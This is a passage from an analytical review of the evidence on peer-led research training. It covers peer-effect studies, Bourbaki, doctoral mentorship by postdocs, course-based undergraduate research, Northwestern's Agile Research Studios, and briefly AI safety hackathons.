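In a companion study, *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) looked at the professors who kept their jobs. He found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who lost local colleagues, even outstanding ones, did not become less productive, although a drop would be expected if scientists learn from the people around them.

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), the working version, estimates how large any effect could have been. If an average department lost a Nobel laureate, the study could rule out, with 95% confidence, a fall of more than 0.0017 papers a year for each remaining physicist, who published about 0.5 on average. For chemists, the limit was 0.05 papers out of 1.69. The result for mathematics is less decisive, because losing one of the top 20 mathematicians could have reduced each colleague's output by up to 0.054 papers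 out of 0.33, or about 16%. The study also found no effect when it looked only at colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics.

By contrast, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to the 2009 version. Mathematicians at the time wrote too few joint papers for a comparison. Productivity did not fall for scientists who had not published with the dismissed colleague for at least four years. Among recent collaborators, it fell even when counting only papers written without the lost coauthor, so the loss of joint work does not explain the whole drop. Many of these coauthors were at other universities.

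Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the contrast between professors and doctoral students to the students' lack of connections. Professors already had contacts outside their own university, since German scientists travelled to one another's lectures, met at conferences and wrote letters constantly. A physics professor in a depleted department could still find out what colleagues in Göttingen or Copenhagen thought of an idea, while a student usually could not.

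In this respect, the members of a peer-led group are more like the students than the professors. But if the missing connections caused much of the harm, the group may not need a resident senior mentor. It might recover part of the loss by working regularly with a senior scientist elsewhere. The coauthor results suggest that this would have to be real collaboration, since people who shared a building with a great scientist but didn't work with one benefited so little.

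### Bourbaki and the missing generation

The most famous success of a peer group in mathematics began in France, where the First World War had killed many of the students at the École Normale Supérieure, the Paris college that trained most of the country's leading mathematicians. Jean Dieudonné, who entered in the 1920s, later estimated that two thirds of the wartime classes had died. His generation learned from men who had made their names before 1914 and often knew little about the newer algebra and topology coming out of Germany. Few mathematicians between the two generations could teach them these subjects.

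In December 1934 Dieudonné, André Weil, Henri Cartan, Claude Chevalley, Jean Delsarte and a few others met in a Paris café to plan a textbook on analysis, because they were dissatisfied with the one French students used. The plan grew into a treatise on the foundations of much of mathematics, which they published under the invented name Nicolas Bourbaki.

According to Dieudonné, one member would draft a chapter and bring it to a meeting, where the others read it aloud and criticised it line by line, mercilessly and often shouting. Visitors sometimes left thinking they had watched a gathering of madmen. A different member then wrote a new version from scratch, which the others might criticise just as harshly at the next meeting. A chapter could go through as many as ten drafts over eight to twelve years, and the group published it only when everyone agreed. Because the author kept changing,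 nobody had to defend a draft as their own for long.

Other groups could easily copy the procedure, but the founders were not beginners. When they started, they were mostly around 30, with doctorates and university posts. They also knew many senior mathematicians. Cartan's father Élie was one of the greatest geometers of the age. Jacques Hadamard, by then in his sixties, ran a seminar at the Collège de France where participants reported on new work from around the world. Weil had studied in Rome, Göttingen and Berlin, and Chevalley had worked in Germany with Emil Artin. So the war had deprived them of a generation of slightly older colleagues, but they had found senior mathematicians who were much older or worked abroad.

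Weil's doctorate also offers an example of a student who did well to ignore a senior. He had proved an important theorem in number theory, and Hadamard urged him not to stop halfway but to go on and prove a related conjecture by Louis Mordell. Weil decided to submit what he had. Mordell's conjecture held out until Gerd Faltings proved it in 1983, more than fifty years later. Hadamard was right that the problem was important, but Weil had the better sense of whether he could solve it. (Weil told the story himself, so Olah's warning about survivorship bias applies here too.)

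Bourbaki's task also suited a group of peers. The members were mostly reorganising known mathematics, so any of them could check a proof on the spot, without waiting years to learn whether a theorem was true. They did exercise taste in deciding which ideas were fundamental. Their unanimity was a drawback here, because even ruthless criticism of drafts will not correct a preference that all the critics share. The treatise gave little space to combinatorics, mathematical physics and much of probability, and later mathematicians criticised the group for it.

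### Who moves in when a star dies

The missing generation may also have helped Bourbaki by leaving fewer established mathematicians to defend the old way of doing mathematics. The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

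They defined a star's subfields by taking each paper on which the star was senior author in the star's last five years, and using a database's similarity algorithm to find other papers on the same subject. This gave 3,076 small subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. They tracked how many papers, excluding the star's own, appeared in each subfield before and after the death.

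After a star died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. The gap kept widening, and after five years the non-collaborators' gains had made up for the collaborators' losses. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% of all biomedical papers by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

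The growth came mainly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought in more recent ideas and built mostly on papers from outside it. So good problems had been available while the star was alive, but capable people elsewhere had not worked on them.

Azoulay and colleagues found few signs that stars had actively kept outsiders away. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had been journal editors. But papers by non-collaborators rose more in subfields where the star had been more eminent, by about 13% where the star's citation count was above the median and about 4% in the rest. They conclude that the prospect of challenging a luminary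 was enough to put people off. Newcomers also seemed to enter less often where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or the remaining researchers formed a tight group, although many of these differences were too uncertain to rely on.

This is the best evidence that senior scientists can narrow the choice of problems, and it bears on Olah's worry about students who adapt their interests to suit an adviser. If a star's reputation deters established scientists in other fields, it probably deters a student in the star's own laboratory even more. A peer-led group has no star to defer to, so it may be freer to try an approach that leaders in the field dislike.

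However, researchers need the ability to contribute to a field as well as the freedom to enter it. The people who moved in were new to the subfield but not necessarily to science, and most would have learned to do research under somebody else. Their total output did not rise, so the new papers replaced work they would have done in other areas. Azoulay and colleagues do not claim that science gained overall, and they point out that a dominant figure may be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results.

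## Who teaches research skills in doctoral laboratories

Most scientists learn to do research as doctoral students, which in biology means joining a laboratory. The student's supervisor, a professor, runs the laboratory and raises its money. The laboratory usually also has postdocs and students at several stages. In the traditional account, the supervisor trains each student as an apprentice. In a rival account, called cascading mentorship, the supervisor trains the postdocs, the postdocs train the senior students, and the senior students train the junior ones.

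*Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) compared the two accounts by following 336 students who began PhDs in the biological sciences at 53 US universities in autumn 2014. Its results are the main evidence for cascading mentorship.

### How Feldon and colleagues measured growth

Each year for four years, the students submitted a piece of research writing, such as a dissertation proposal, an examination paper or a draft manuscript, that they had written alone within the previous four months. Two raters scored it blind on twelve skills: setting the study in context, using the literature, framing testable hypotheses, choosing controls, designing experiments, selecting data, analysing data, presenting results, drawing conclusions, considering alternative explanations, identifying limitations and discussing implications.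 The raters' scores were very consistent, with reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. These scores are better evidence of skill than a student's own opinion or a list of joint publications.

Each year, the students also reported who in their laboratory took part in ten activities, including discussing current ideas in the field, using the literature, identifying a question to investigate and designing experiments. They could tick supervisors, other faculty, postdocs, senior students, junior students, technicians and undergraduates. Feldon and colleagues used the answers from the second year, when students joined a permanent laboratory, to predict later growth.

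To track progress from one year to the next, the study used a statistical procedure that grouped students with similar scores into a high, a middle and a low cluster each year. Students who scored well on experimental design usually scored well on everything else, either because the skills develop together or because raters formed a general impression of each document. The study counted students as making progress if they moved up a cluster or stayed in the top one. 37% of students did so between the first and second years, 24% between the second and third, and only 7% between the third and fourth. However, the procedure drew new clusters each year and their average scores rose over time, so a student could drop a cluster without writing any worse.

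Feldon and colleagues also grouped students by how their scores changed over all four years. About 35% improved steadily, 13% got worse and then better, and the other 52% stayed flat or declined, although every student had a supervisor. The lack of improvement may partly reflect differences in the documents from year to year, since a proposal gives a student less chance to show skill at interpreting results than a finished manuscript does.

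The published sizes of these groups, 75, 39 and 153, add up to 267, but the analysis covered 297 students. The percentages imply that 105 students improved steadily, not 75, which would bring the total to 297. The accepted manuscript by Feldon and colleagues has the same wrong figure, so the error is probably a typing mistake that nobody caught before publication. It need not affect the main results.

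### Near-peers predicted growth, but supervisors and peers did not

Four of the relationships that Feldon and colleagues tested were positive and statistically significant:

| Who took part in what | Type of growth | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdocs in laboratory discussions | Progress from third to fourth year | 5.14 | 1.69 to 15.60 |
| Senior students in laboratory discussions | Progress from third to fourth year | 4.50 | 1.39 to 14.58 |
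| Postdocs in laboratory discussions | Steady improvement over four years | 4.20 | 1.59 to 11.10 |
| Senior students in using the literature | Progress from second to third year | 3.85 | 1.07 to 13.89 |

Feldon and colleagues describe students as 4.20 or 5.14 "times as likely" to improve, and Makowski wrote in The Scientist, in *Postdocs More Important to Grad Students' Skills than PIs Are*, that they were five times more likely. But these figures are odds ratios, and the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 20% of students improve steadily when postdocs stay out of discussions. Their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.20 gives odds of 1.05 for students whose postdocs take part, which is a chance of 1.05 / 2.05, or 51%. Those students are about 2.6 times as likely to improve, not 4.2 times.

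The two measures are closer when the outcome is rare. If 2.5% of students make progress between the third and fourth years without postdocs in discussions, an odds ratio of 5.14 implies that about 12% would with them. Progress would be nearly five times as likely, but only nine more students in every hundred would make it, compared with 31 in the previous example.

Nothing supervisors did in the laboratory predicted growth, and neither did the amount or quality of students' contact with faculty. Interactions with peers, whether about research or personal life, did not predict growth either, nor did junior students' involvement in laboratory activities. Headlines such as Chemistry World's *In a surprising twist it's postdocs, not supervisors* leave out the result for peers, which is at least as important for peer-led groups as the result for supervisors. Only near-peers' involvement predicted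 growth, so the study supports learning from near-peers rather than from equals.

The study by Feldon and colleagues doesn't show that groups of equals fail, because it measured contact with peers through four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student discussed topics in the field with other students. A student who chatted over lunch could give the same answers as one whose group criticised a draft every week. *The Butler Didn't Do It*, a set of slides by Feldon on doctoral training, describes a more relevant comparison. He and his colleagues sorted students into those who interacted a lot with both faculty and peers, those who did so with peers only, and those who had little contact with either. These patterns were related to second-year research skill differently for men and women, so relying on peers had no simple advantage or disadvantage. Even the peers-only students had faculty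 around them in their doctoral programme.

### How much the result can bear

This was an observational study, and students do not join laboratories at random. Laboratories with postdocs may be richer and attract better students. But having postdocs did not predict growth unless they took part in discussions, which counts against wealth as the whole explanation. (Idaho State University's *College of Education faculty member publishes paper in Proceedings of the National* (2019), an announcement from the employer of one of the researchers, wrongly credits the postdocs' "presence".) Postdocs who take part in discussions may still be a sign of a well-run laboratory, and the supervisor usually runs it. Supervisors hire the postdocs, decide who comes to meetings and set the tone of the discussion. Students may learn a great deal because a supervisor does this well, but the analysis would attribute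 that learning to the postdocs.

Supervisors' participation also probably varies too little for a survey like this to detect their influence. Nearly every supervisor joins laboratory discussions, so there would be few students without a participating supervisor to compare with the rest. Waldinger could measure what professors contributed because the Nazi dismissals removed some of them, whereas every student here had a supervisor. Feldon and colleagues found a significant relationship for postdocs but not for supervisors, which doesn't show that the two differ significantly. The intervals are so wide that supervisors could matter quite a lot without the survey detecting it.

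The intervals are wide partly because only about 21 of the 297 students (7%) made progress late in their PhDs, and both of the largest odds ratios depend on those students. Even the result for steady improvement is very imprecise. In the example above, where 20% improve without postdocs in discussions, the interval of 1.59 to 11.10 means that anywhere from 28% to 74% might improve with postdocs.

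Many students' writing samples were also missing. The share of missing scores rose from 31% in the first year to as much as 57% in the fourth, so the model estimated many students' final positions from their earlier work. A statistical test found no significant pattern in the gaps (p = 0.09), but it could only use the data that students had supplied, so it could have missed a tendency for students to stop sending in work when their projects were going badly.

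Feldon and colleagues ran 234 tests, checking 78 predictors against each of three outcomes. If none of the predictors had a real relationship with growth, about 12 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The researchers corrected for this by limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so we shouldn't dismiss the findings as luck alone. But the pattern is uneven. Discussions with postdocs in the second year predicted progress between the third and fourth years but not between the second and third, when we might expect the effect to be strongest. Senior students' participation in discussions predicted progress in one year but not steady improvement over four years, although Feldon and colleagues report both in their abstract.

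### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with new students. The CV of Litson (2024), who co-led the paper, lists many later papers and talks, several about the same students, but no replication of the postdoc finding. Other researchers can access the data, and Feldon and Litson have run workshops on using them, so an independent team could at least check the analysis.

In *Mentoring Relationships Between Doctoral Students and Postdocs in the Lab Sciences*, Blaney, Kang and colleagues (2020) used interviews with 53 students to look more closely at what postdocs do. Students most often described ongoing, hands-on help at the laboratory bench, especially when an experiment went wrong. Those who described such help also had better mental health. Because the interviews come from the same research project as the original result, they help explain it but don't independently confirm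 it.

A much larger survey from Japan suggests the opposite. *Impact of Ph.D. training* (Shibayama and Kobayashi, 2017) used answers from 5,052 people who had finished doctoral programmes in all subjects about a year and a half earlier. They named the two researchers who had instructed them most and rated how often each had done so on a five-point scale, from never to weekly or more. Each step up the scale for the official supervisor was associated with about 15% higher odds of getting the degree on time. Frequent instruction from postdocs or senior students had no such association. It was positively associated only with satisfaction, and in science, engineering and agriculture it was associated with a lower chance of an academic career.

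The survey's design put postdocs at a slight disadvantage. Graduates could name only two people, so naming a postdoc left one fewer place for a professor, and respondents might not have counted help from group discussions as instruction. Finishing on time is also a poor measure of research skill, because a supervisor can speed up a degree by giving the student a safe project. Publications are a closer measure, and more instruction from the supervisor made no significant difference to them overall. Instruction from a professor at another university did, though each step up the scale went with only about 4% more papers. Shibayama and Kobayashi also warn that students can be satisfied with training that has not improved their performance, which is a reason to be careful with any programme evaluated by its participants' satisfaction.

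*Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* describes two randomised trials built on short fictional scenarios. About 300 students in each comparison chose between acceptable and poor research practices. Reading about a postdoc's experience made almost no difference, with 43% of students choosing the poor practice compared with 45% of the others. When the scenario included a supervisor who did not object, 40% chose it, compared with 29% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, and a fictional colleague has less influence than a real one, but the trials provide no evidence that students follow postdocs more than supervisors.

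### Technique from postdocs, direction from supervisors

These results are easier to reconcile if postdocs and supervisors teach different things. *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities* (Kemp, Lazarus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 32 students, at one British and one American university, about whom they learned from. Twenty-six said they learned technique mainly from postdocs or more senior students, and 24 said their supervisors had little or no part in teaching it. Yet 30 of the 32 called the relationship with their supervisor very important or the most important one they had. They valued supervisors for money, contacts, confidence and guidance on the overall project. One student said his supervisor was not much help with experiments but was very good at telling him which direction to take and when to change topics. Fellow students mostly provided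 sympathy, since they were going through the same difficulties.

The students learned much of their tactical taste from near-peers and got strategic advice from a senior mentor. The interviews recorded what students believed they had learned but didn't test their skills, and both universities were exceptionally well staffed. The few supervisors who did teach technique were usually junior academics with small groups, and one student met such a supervisor four or five times a week. So postdocs may teach technique mainly because they are present when an experiment fails, and senior scientists can teach it too if they are present.

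Feldon and colleagues scored twelve skills, but choosing a problem was not one of them. Several of the skills, such as designing experiments and considering alternative explanations, belong to tactical taste. Setting a study in context and discussing its implications come closer to strategic taste, but a student can do both well for a question that somebody else chose. A student can also write an excellent proposal for an experiment that isn't worth doing. The survey included a question about who in the laboratory identified questions to investigate, and the answers did not predict growth. This shows only that students' writing improved about as much no matter who chose the question.

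Supervisors usually choose the research problem. Shibayama and Kobayashi summarise earlier studies of laboratories where supervisors identified the problems and students carried out the experiments. Postdocs may not get much practice at choosing problems either. *Competing Discourses of Scientific Identity among Postdoctoral Scholars in the Biomedical Sciences* contrasts two roles that postdocs recognise, the bench scientist and the principal investigator. The bench scientist is expert in designing and fixing experiments and carries out other people's scientific visions, while the principal investigator forms those visions. A postdoc who has spent years as a bench scientist can teach a student a great deal about experiments without having chosen a research direction. Feldon said after his paper came out that good supervisors probably help students to think more strategically about their science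 and careers, and that postdocs do not have a supervisor's full experience.

Supervisors are less reliable as judges of a student's skills. In an earlier study described in Feldon's slides, he and his colleagues interviewed 74 pairs of students and research mentors about the student's strengths and weaknesses. Most pairs named unrelated skills. When both named the same skill, they disagreed about half the time on whether it was a strength or a weakness. For most skills, the mentors' opinions in the autumn matched the scores for the student's written work in only about half of the comparisons. A peer-led group that scored its members' drafts against clear criteria might therefore give more accurate feedback on these skills than a supervisor's general impression.

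Feldon's slides also compare 36 students who scored highly with 39 who did not. Both groups described close and friendly relationships with their advisers, but differed in who did the thinking. A low scorer said, "big decisions are decided by my advisor". A high scorer said his adviser "wants you to try to figure it out on your own first", and another brought his own solution to his adviser for criticism. This resembles Nanda's advice to predict a mentor's answer before asking for it. Advisers may simply give more freedom to students who are already good, so the comparison doesn't prove that independence improves skill. Members of a peer-led group also have to work things out for themselves, but the high scorers could then take their answer to someone with more experience.

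## Undergraduate research with little faculty time

Universities have more undergraduates who want research experience than professors with time to supervise them. They have tried to solve this by turning laboratory courses into research projects and by having postdocs and PhD students supervise undergraduates. One professor at Northwestern University has trained students to help one another. Each programme leaves some decisions to the students. For developing research taste, the kind of decisions they make matters more than how many students take part, because a student who works on a professor's question can practise designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing the question.

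### Courses that do real research

In course-based research, a whole class investigates a question nobody has answered yet, instead of repeating experiments with known answers. The traditional alternative is an apprenticeship in a professor's laboratory, which usually takes a few students with good grades. A research course is open to most students and typically has 30 or more under one instructor.

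One of the largest examples is SEA-PHAGES, in which students, mostly in their first two years at university, search for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Each student collects a sample of soil or compost, mixes an extract with bacteria on a plate and looks for clear spots where a virus has killed them. The student then purifies the virus, names it and extracts its DNA. In the second term, the class locates the genes in some of the new genomes and compares them with those of known phages. According to *Wildy Prize Lecture, 2020–2021*, the techniques are simple enough that students need no research experience and the programme does not need to select them.

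*An inclusive Research Education Community (iREC)* (Hanauer, Graham and colleagues, 2017) reports that 16,300 students took part in the programme's first nine years. They isolated about 10,000 phages and sequenced about 1,400, and the work led to more than 70 publications, 40 of them short genome announcements. The central organisation cost about $500 per student, and this was falling as more colleges joined. Colleges paid for their own instructors and materials. The programme has since grown to more than 170 schools and 5,500 students a year.

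Phage researchers in Pittsburgh chose the research question, not the students. *Mycobacteriophages* explains that the researchers wanted far more phages than they had and designed the programme to get them. They chose well, because phages are so numerous and varied that a beginner has a good chance of finding one with a new genome, and sequencing is cheap. Thousands of students benefited from this one use of strategic taste by a few senior scientists, without having to exercise any themselves.

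Hanauer and colleagues surveyed 2,850 students at 67 institutions, some in SEA-PHAGES and some in traditional laboratory courses, and matched the two groups on background and academic record. The SEA-PHAGES students felt more ownership of their projects, identified more strongly as scientists and talked about their work with more people, but they were no more confident in their ability to work as scientists. They also took more science courses over the next three terms, which is better evidence than a survey answer, though students were not randomly assigned to courses. Students can evidently feel that a project is theirs even when someone else chose the question, so a high ownership score is not a sign of strategic taste.

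The Freshman Research Initiative (FRI) at the University of Texas at Austin offers more choice, with more than 25 research areas, including autonomous robots, biofuels and the chemistry of wine. But The Texas Scientist's *Doing Real Science* describes the programme as putting 900 students a year to work on faculty members' questions. Students can choose an area that interests them, but they will not find out from the course whether a different question in that area would have been more worthwhile.

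*Early Engagement in Course-based Research Increases Graduation Rates* (Rodenbusch, Hernandez and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,449 FRI students with 2,449 others at the same university who had similar test scores, school courses and family backgrounds. FRI is a sequence of three courses, and the results depended heavily on how many a student took. The percentages below are approximate because they come from applying the study's odds ratios to its estimate for a typical comparison student.

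| Courses taken | Odds ratio for a STEM degree (98.3% interval) | Approximate share | Odds ratio for graduating within six years (98.3% interval) | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison group) | 1 | 71% | 1 | 66% |
| First only | 0.69 (0.41 to 1.16) | 63% | 0.63 (0.36 to 1.10) | 55% |
| First two | 1.37 (0.92 to 2.04) | 77% | 1.07 (0.64 to 1.78) | 68% |
| All three | 6.08 (3.65 to 10.12) | 94% | 2.43 (1.34 to 4.43) | 83% |

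Only the students who took all three courses did significantly better than the comparison group. UT Austin's announcement, *Hands-On Science Courses Boost Graduation Rates and STEM Retention* (2016), omits this and says that for every ten participants, two more will graduate and three more will earn degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

Students who are losing interest in science probably tend to stop after the first course, so those who reach the third would be the keenest. The matching used what the university knew about students when they arrived, so it could not correct for this. A fairer comparison would include everyone who started. If three quarters of them stopped after the first course and the rest took all three, about 71% would earn STEM degrees, the same as in the comparison group. If half took all three and the others split evenly between one course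 and two, the figure would be about 82%. The benefit of joining FRI could therefore be anything from negligible to substantial, depending on how many students left at each stage.

Even a large benefit would mean only that students were more likely to stay in science. *Faculty curriculum development to open the gates to STEM* (2026), a more recent matched study of course-based research, also mainly measures retention and grades. Students who stay have more time to develop research taste, but earning a degree isn't evidence that they have developed it.

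### How little anyone measured

Evidence about what students learn from research is much weaker than evidence about whether they stay. *Undergraduate research experiences* (Linn, Palmer and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 60 studies of research courses and laboratory apprenticeships, all from the previous five years. More than half relied entirely on surveys or interviews in which students described their own progress. Only four directly measured gains in research ability or understanding of the science.

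Students nearly always rated the experience highly, which is weak evidence that they gained any skill. Linn and colleagues also point out that many programmes select students who already intend to become scientists, then count it as a success when they continue in science.

The few studies that measured understanding found little or no gain after a year in a laboratory. Students learned to set up experiments and collect data, but could rarely relate their analysis to a research question. One team that shadowed eight undergraduates found that they mostly ran experiments, with little understanding of why the experiments were designed that way. In their second year in the laboratory, some students began to interpret findings and form new research questions.

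A beginner may therefore need more than a year in a laboratory before getting much practice at strategic taste, and most programmes are shorter than that. The delay may be partly due to the setting, because research laboratories often work on questions that undergraduate courses never cover, and students must learn the subject before they can tell a good question from a bad one. A peer-led group could shorten the delay by picking a subject its members already understand, but it would have to find an important question in that subject without a laboratory's existing research to draw on.

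### Undergraduates who also talk to the professor

Linn and colleagues found that undergraduates in laboratories spent most of their time with PhD students and postdocs, who tended to teach the technical side of a project. Professors were more likely to ask students to explain their reasoning. Doctoral students told Kemp and colleagues about a similar division.

In *A Social Capital Perspective on the Mentoring of Undergraduate Life Science Researchers* (2016), Melissa Aikens and colleagues asked whether it matters if the undergraduate deals with the professor directly. They studied triads of an undergraduate, a "postgraduate" (a PhD student or postdoc) and a professor. *Race and Gender Differences in Undergraduate Research Mentoring Structures and Research Outcomes* calls a triad open if the postgraduate talks to both of the others but the undergraduate and the professor do not talk to each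 other. In a closed triad, all three talk to each other. Direct contact could matter because a postgraduate who relays a professor's advice may leave out the reasons for it.

Undergraduates whose only mentor was a postgraduate still reported benefits, but those who also had direct contact with a professor reported larger ones. Students in closed triads reported the greatest gains in thinking and working like a scientist. Joshi, Aikens and Dolan (2019), in *Direct ties to a faculty mentor related to positive outcomes*, again linked direct contact with a professor to better outcomes, this time in a national sample of more than 1,000 life sciences undergraduates.

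The students in these studies judged their own progress, a weakness that Linn and colleagues complained of. Professors may also make time for undergraduates who have already impressed them, and students planning a PhD have a reason to seek out a professor who can write them a reference. When Feldon and colleagues had raters score doctoral students' writing blind, contact with faculty did not predict improvement. So we can't be sure that the professor's involvement improved anyone's research. The triad studies do suggest that near-peers and senior mentors are not simply substitutes for each other, but they don't cover undergraduates who had neither.

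### A fortnight in an Agile Research Studio

*Agile Research Studios* (Zhang, Easterday and colleagues, 2017) criticizes cascading mentorship for relying on PhD students who are still learning how to do research and how to teach it. It describes a system in which one professor can train 20 or more students by sharing the mentoring among everyone in the group. The system borrows methods from agile software development, in which teams plan and review their work in short cycles called sprints.

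Haoqi Zhang started the programme, Design, Technology, and Research (DTR), at Northwestern in 2014, before he had tenure. Students take it as a course, usually for several ten-week quarters, and design, build and test new software. In winter 2016 it had 21 students, including 18 undergraduates and two PhD students, working on 13 projects in teams of one to three.

A sprint lasts two weeks. The team begins by listing what it wants to finish, breaking this into tasks and estimating the effort each will take. It then presents the plan to a special interest group of up to six students with related projects, led by Zhang or by a PhD student who is learning to lead. The others ask how the plan serves the larger research goal, what the team will have produced by the end, whether it has considered alternatives and whether it has enough time.

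New students often planned poorly, spending too long on complicated features they didn't need to test their research idea. With advice from mentors, they learned to run small tests early and build only what the next test required. One student resolved to remember that "everything has to be tied back to research outcomes". Students practice tactical taste this way, and they get criticism before the team has wasted two weeks.

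During the week, Zhang encourages anyone who has been stuck for more than 30 minutes to ask for help, often by posting in an online chat. The whole studio also meets for about three hours. Students say what they need and rate how well they could help with one another's tasks, and software pairs them so that each gives and receives help. They also present unfinished work for criticism and attend short lessons on topics such as study design.

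Halfway through the sprint, the team returns to its special interest group to discuss obstacles. At the end, the team reviews what it achieved and why the plan did or didn't work. Students also keep a research diary, and each quarter they complete a long self-assessment and discuss it with a mentor.

The records show that students became reasonably good at predicting how many hours they would work. In 59 of 84 sprints, their reported hours were within 20% of what they had planned, though they also postponed 23% of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein would consider these good conditions for learning, since students get clear feedback every two weeks. But students learn from this feedback only whether they planned a realistic amount of work, not whether the project was worth doing.

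### Twelve hours a week

Zhang and colleagues put the professor's time in a typical week at under 12 hours. Five hours went to the five special interest groups, three to the studio meeting and four to individual requests for help. Dividing 12 hours by 21 students gives about 34 minutes each, less than the hour many supervisors would spend on a weekly meeting.

That figure understates how much contact the students had. Each could expect about an hour a week in a small group with the professor or a PhD student, plus three hours in the same room as the professor and everyone else. The figure also leaves out the time PhD students spent leading groups. It covers only a typical week, and Zhang worked considerably longer before paper and grant deadlines, when he reviewed and edited drafts.

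The claim that the system needs no extra faculty time is also hard to test. Zhang and colleagues did not record how many hours the same professor would have spent on a smaller group, or compare DTR with a similar group run differently. Twelve hours is little time compared with one-to-one mentoring for 21 people, but it is more than many professors now give to undergraduates.

In its first two years, DTR had 36 students, who led 18 projects and published six papers and three extended abstracts at peer-reviewed conferences. Three won prizes in student research competitions. Undergraduates rarely produce this much. Zhang and colleagues mention that honours thesis students at the same university published infrequently, if at all, though they call this comparison anecdotal. DTR interviewed applicants and chose those who had suitable technical skills and seemed to cope well with failure and ambiguity,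 so some of its success must come from selection.

The study relies on self-assessments, project logs and records of who helped whom, and does not measure learning directly. Zhang also designed the programme, taught it and led the research on it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and note that short cycles suit software, where students can build and test something in two weeks, but may be harder to use in other fields.

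### Who chose the projects at DTR

DTR gives undergraduates more say over their research than SEA-PHAGES or FRI does, but the professor still guides their choice. Each new student brainstorms ideas with the professor, who helps narrow them to those that the student can manage and that should contribute to the group's research. The student makes the final choice from these and can choose again when a project ends or their interests change.

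By that stage, a senior mentor has already removed the ideas that are impossible, trivial or too far from the group's interests. A student may learn from watching this, especially after two or three rounds, but ending up with a good project is not evidence that the student could have rejected the bad ideas without help. Zhang also chose the broad research area and decided with current students whom to admit. The 2017 paper accurately describes the result as independent research along a faculty member's core research directions, but this is a limited form of independence.

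Peers seem to have been most useful for testing prototypes and helping with programming. Over four quarters, students recorded 372 successful requests for help, and in 329 of these the helper was working on a different project. The most common requests were for somebody to test a prototype (103) or help with web and mobile programming (81). Only 41 requests concerned the direction of the research, and in 34 of those the help came from within the student's own special interest group. Advice about direction seems to have required someone who knew the subject, whereas students could ask almost anybody to test an app.

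Peers can give such advice, at least in a group that shares a topic and meets every week with someone more experienced. Nobody checked whether the advice was good. Zhang and colleagues found that students still struggled to ask for help with open-ended problems, such as framing an argument or refining a research direction. This help may be harder to ask for than help with a programming error, because a student with a weak research question may not realise that there is anything to ask about.

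### DTR after eleven years

In the 2025 talk *Fostering Self-Direction through Design, Technology, and Research (DTR)*, Zhang counted 176 students, more than 70 projects and 30 papers and extended abstracts over 11 years. Nine of those publications came from the first two years, which leaves about 21 for the next nine years. The publication rate fell from four or five a year to a little over two, although the programme took in almost as many new students each year as before.

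This may not mean that the research got worse. In DTR's *Annual Letter, 2025* (2025), Zhang writes that he has come to care less about the number of publications and more about careful thinking and how students change as people, and he accepts that his group may be slower to publish. He may be right, but this makes the programme's later success harder for an outsider to judge. DTR undergraduates have won research grants 73 times, which at least shows that others thought their proposals worth funding.

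One of the letter's exercises comes close to training strategic taste. Students refine their answer to the same task every week for a quarter. In the autumn, they worked on a single example that would show what problem their project addressed and why existing solutions failed. In the spring, they tried to state the project's "cool idea, and cool finding". A peer-led group could easily copy this, and the repetition would give members many chances to notice that a project has no clear purpose. In DTR, though, Zhang points out the gaps in each version and adjusts the task to suit the student.

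In the talk, Zhang identifies this kind of coaching as the main difficulty. He argues that students and coaches both focus too much on faults in the work and too little on the habits that caused them. In his example, a student named Stella worries that her prototype won't be ready for testing. Anyone can see that it lacks an important feature. A coach who has followed her for several weeks may also notice that she spends her time on less important parts of the software, doesn't ask for help, and works harder when overwhelmed instead of reconsidering her plan. The coach suggests a rough version that she can test this week, then asks her to look out for the habit.

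Zhang and his students are building software that keeps track of such habits between meetings. This could also help peers, because notes on how each member works may reveal patterns that nobody would see in one conversation. For now, the programme described in the letter depends heavily on one senior person. Zhang interrupts students when they ignore a major risk to their project, tells them bluntly when their approach will cause trouble, and spends the breaks talking to those he has not yet reached. He also meets every student alone at the end of each quarter.

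It is unclear how well the system works when other people run it. Zhang's organisation, Agile Research University, has supported more than 70 faculty members elsewhere, but his figures for students and publications cover only his own studio. He says DTR is in many ways difficult to replicate and the guides he offers to other professors are out of date.

Zhang's attempt to use the same methods in an ordinary course had mixed results. Since 2021 he has taught HCI Studio, a one-quarter introduction to human–computer interaction for up to 50 students, with a teaching assistant. Some students said they had learned more than in any other class. Others resented having to work out for themselves how to fix their designs, or took criticism of the designs as criticism of themselves. In DTR, Zhang can work through such reactions with a student over several quarters, but he has no time for that in HCI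 Studio.

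## Weekend hackathons in AI safety

Students in DTR spend months on a project that a professor helped them choose. At a research hackathon, a small team picks its own question on a Friday evening and hands in a report about 48 hours later, so beginners make a choice that most training programmes make for them. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (Falk, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) defines a hackathon as a time-limited event in which teams work on a project that interests them and try to make something to share with the other participants. The first hackathons, in the early 2000s, were for writing software. Apart Research, a non-profit that recruits and trains AI safety researchers, had run 55 events by early 2026.

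### What a team practises in 48 hours

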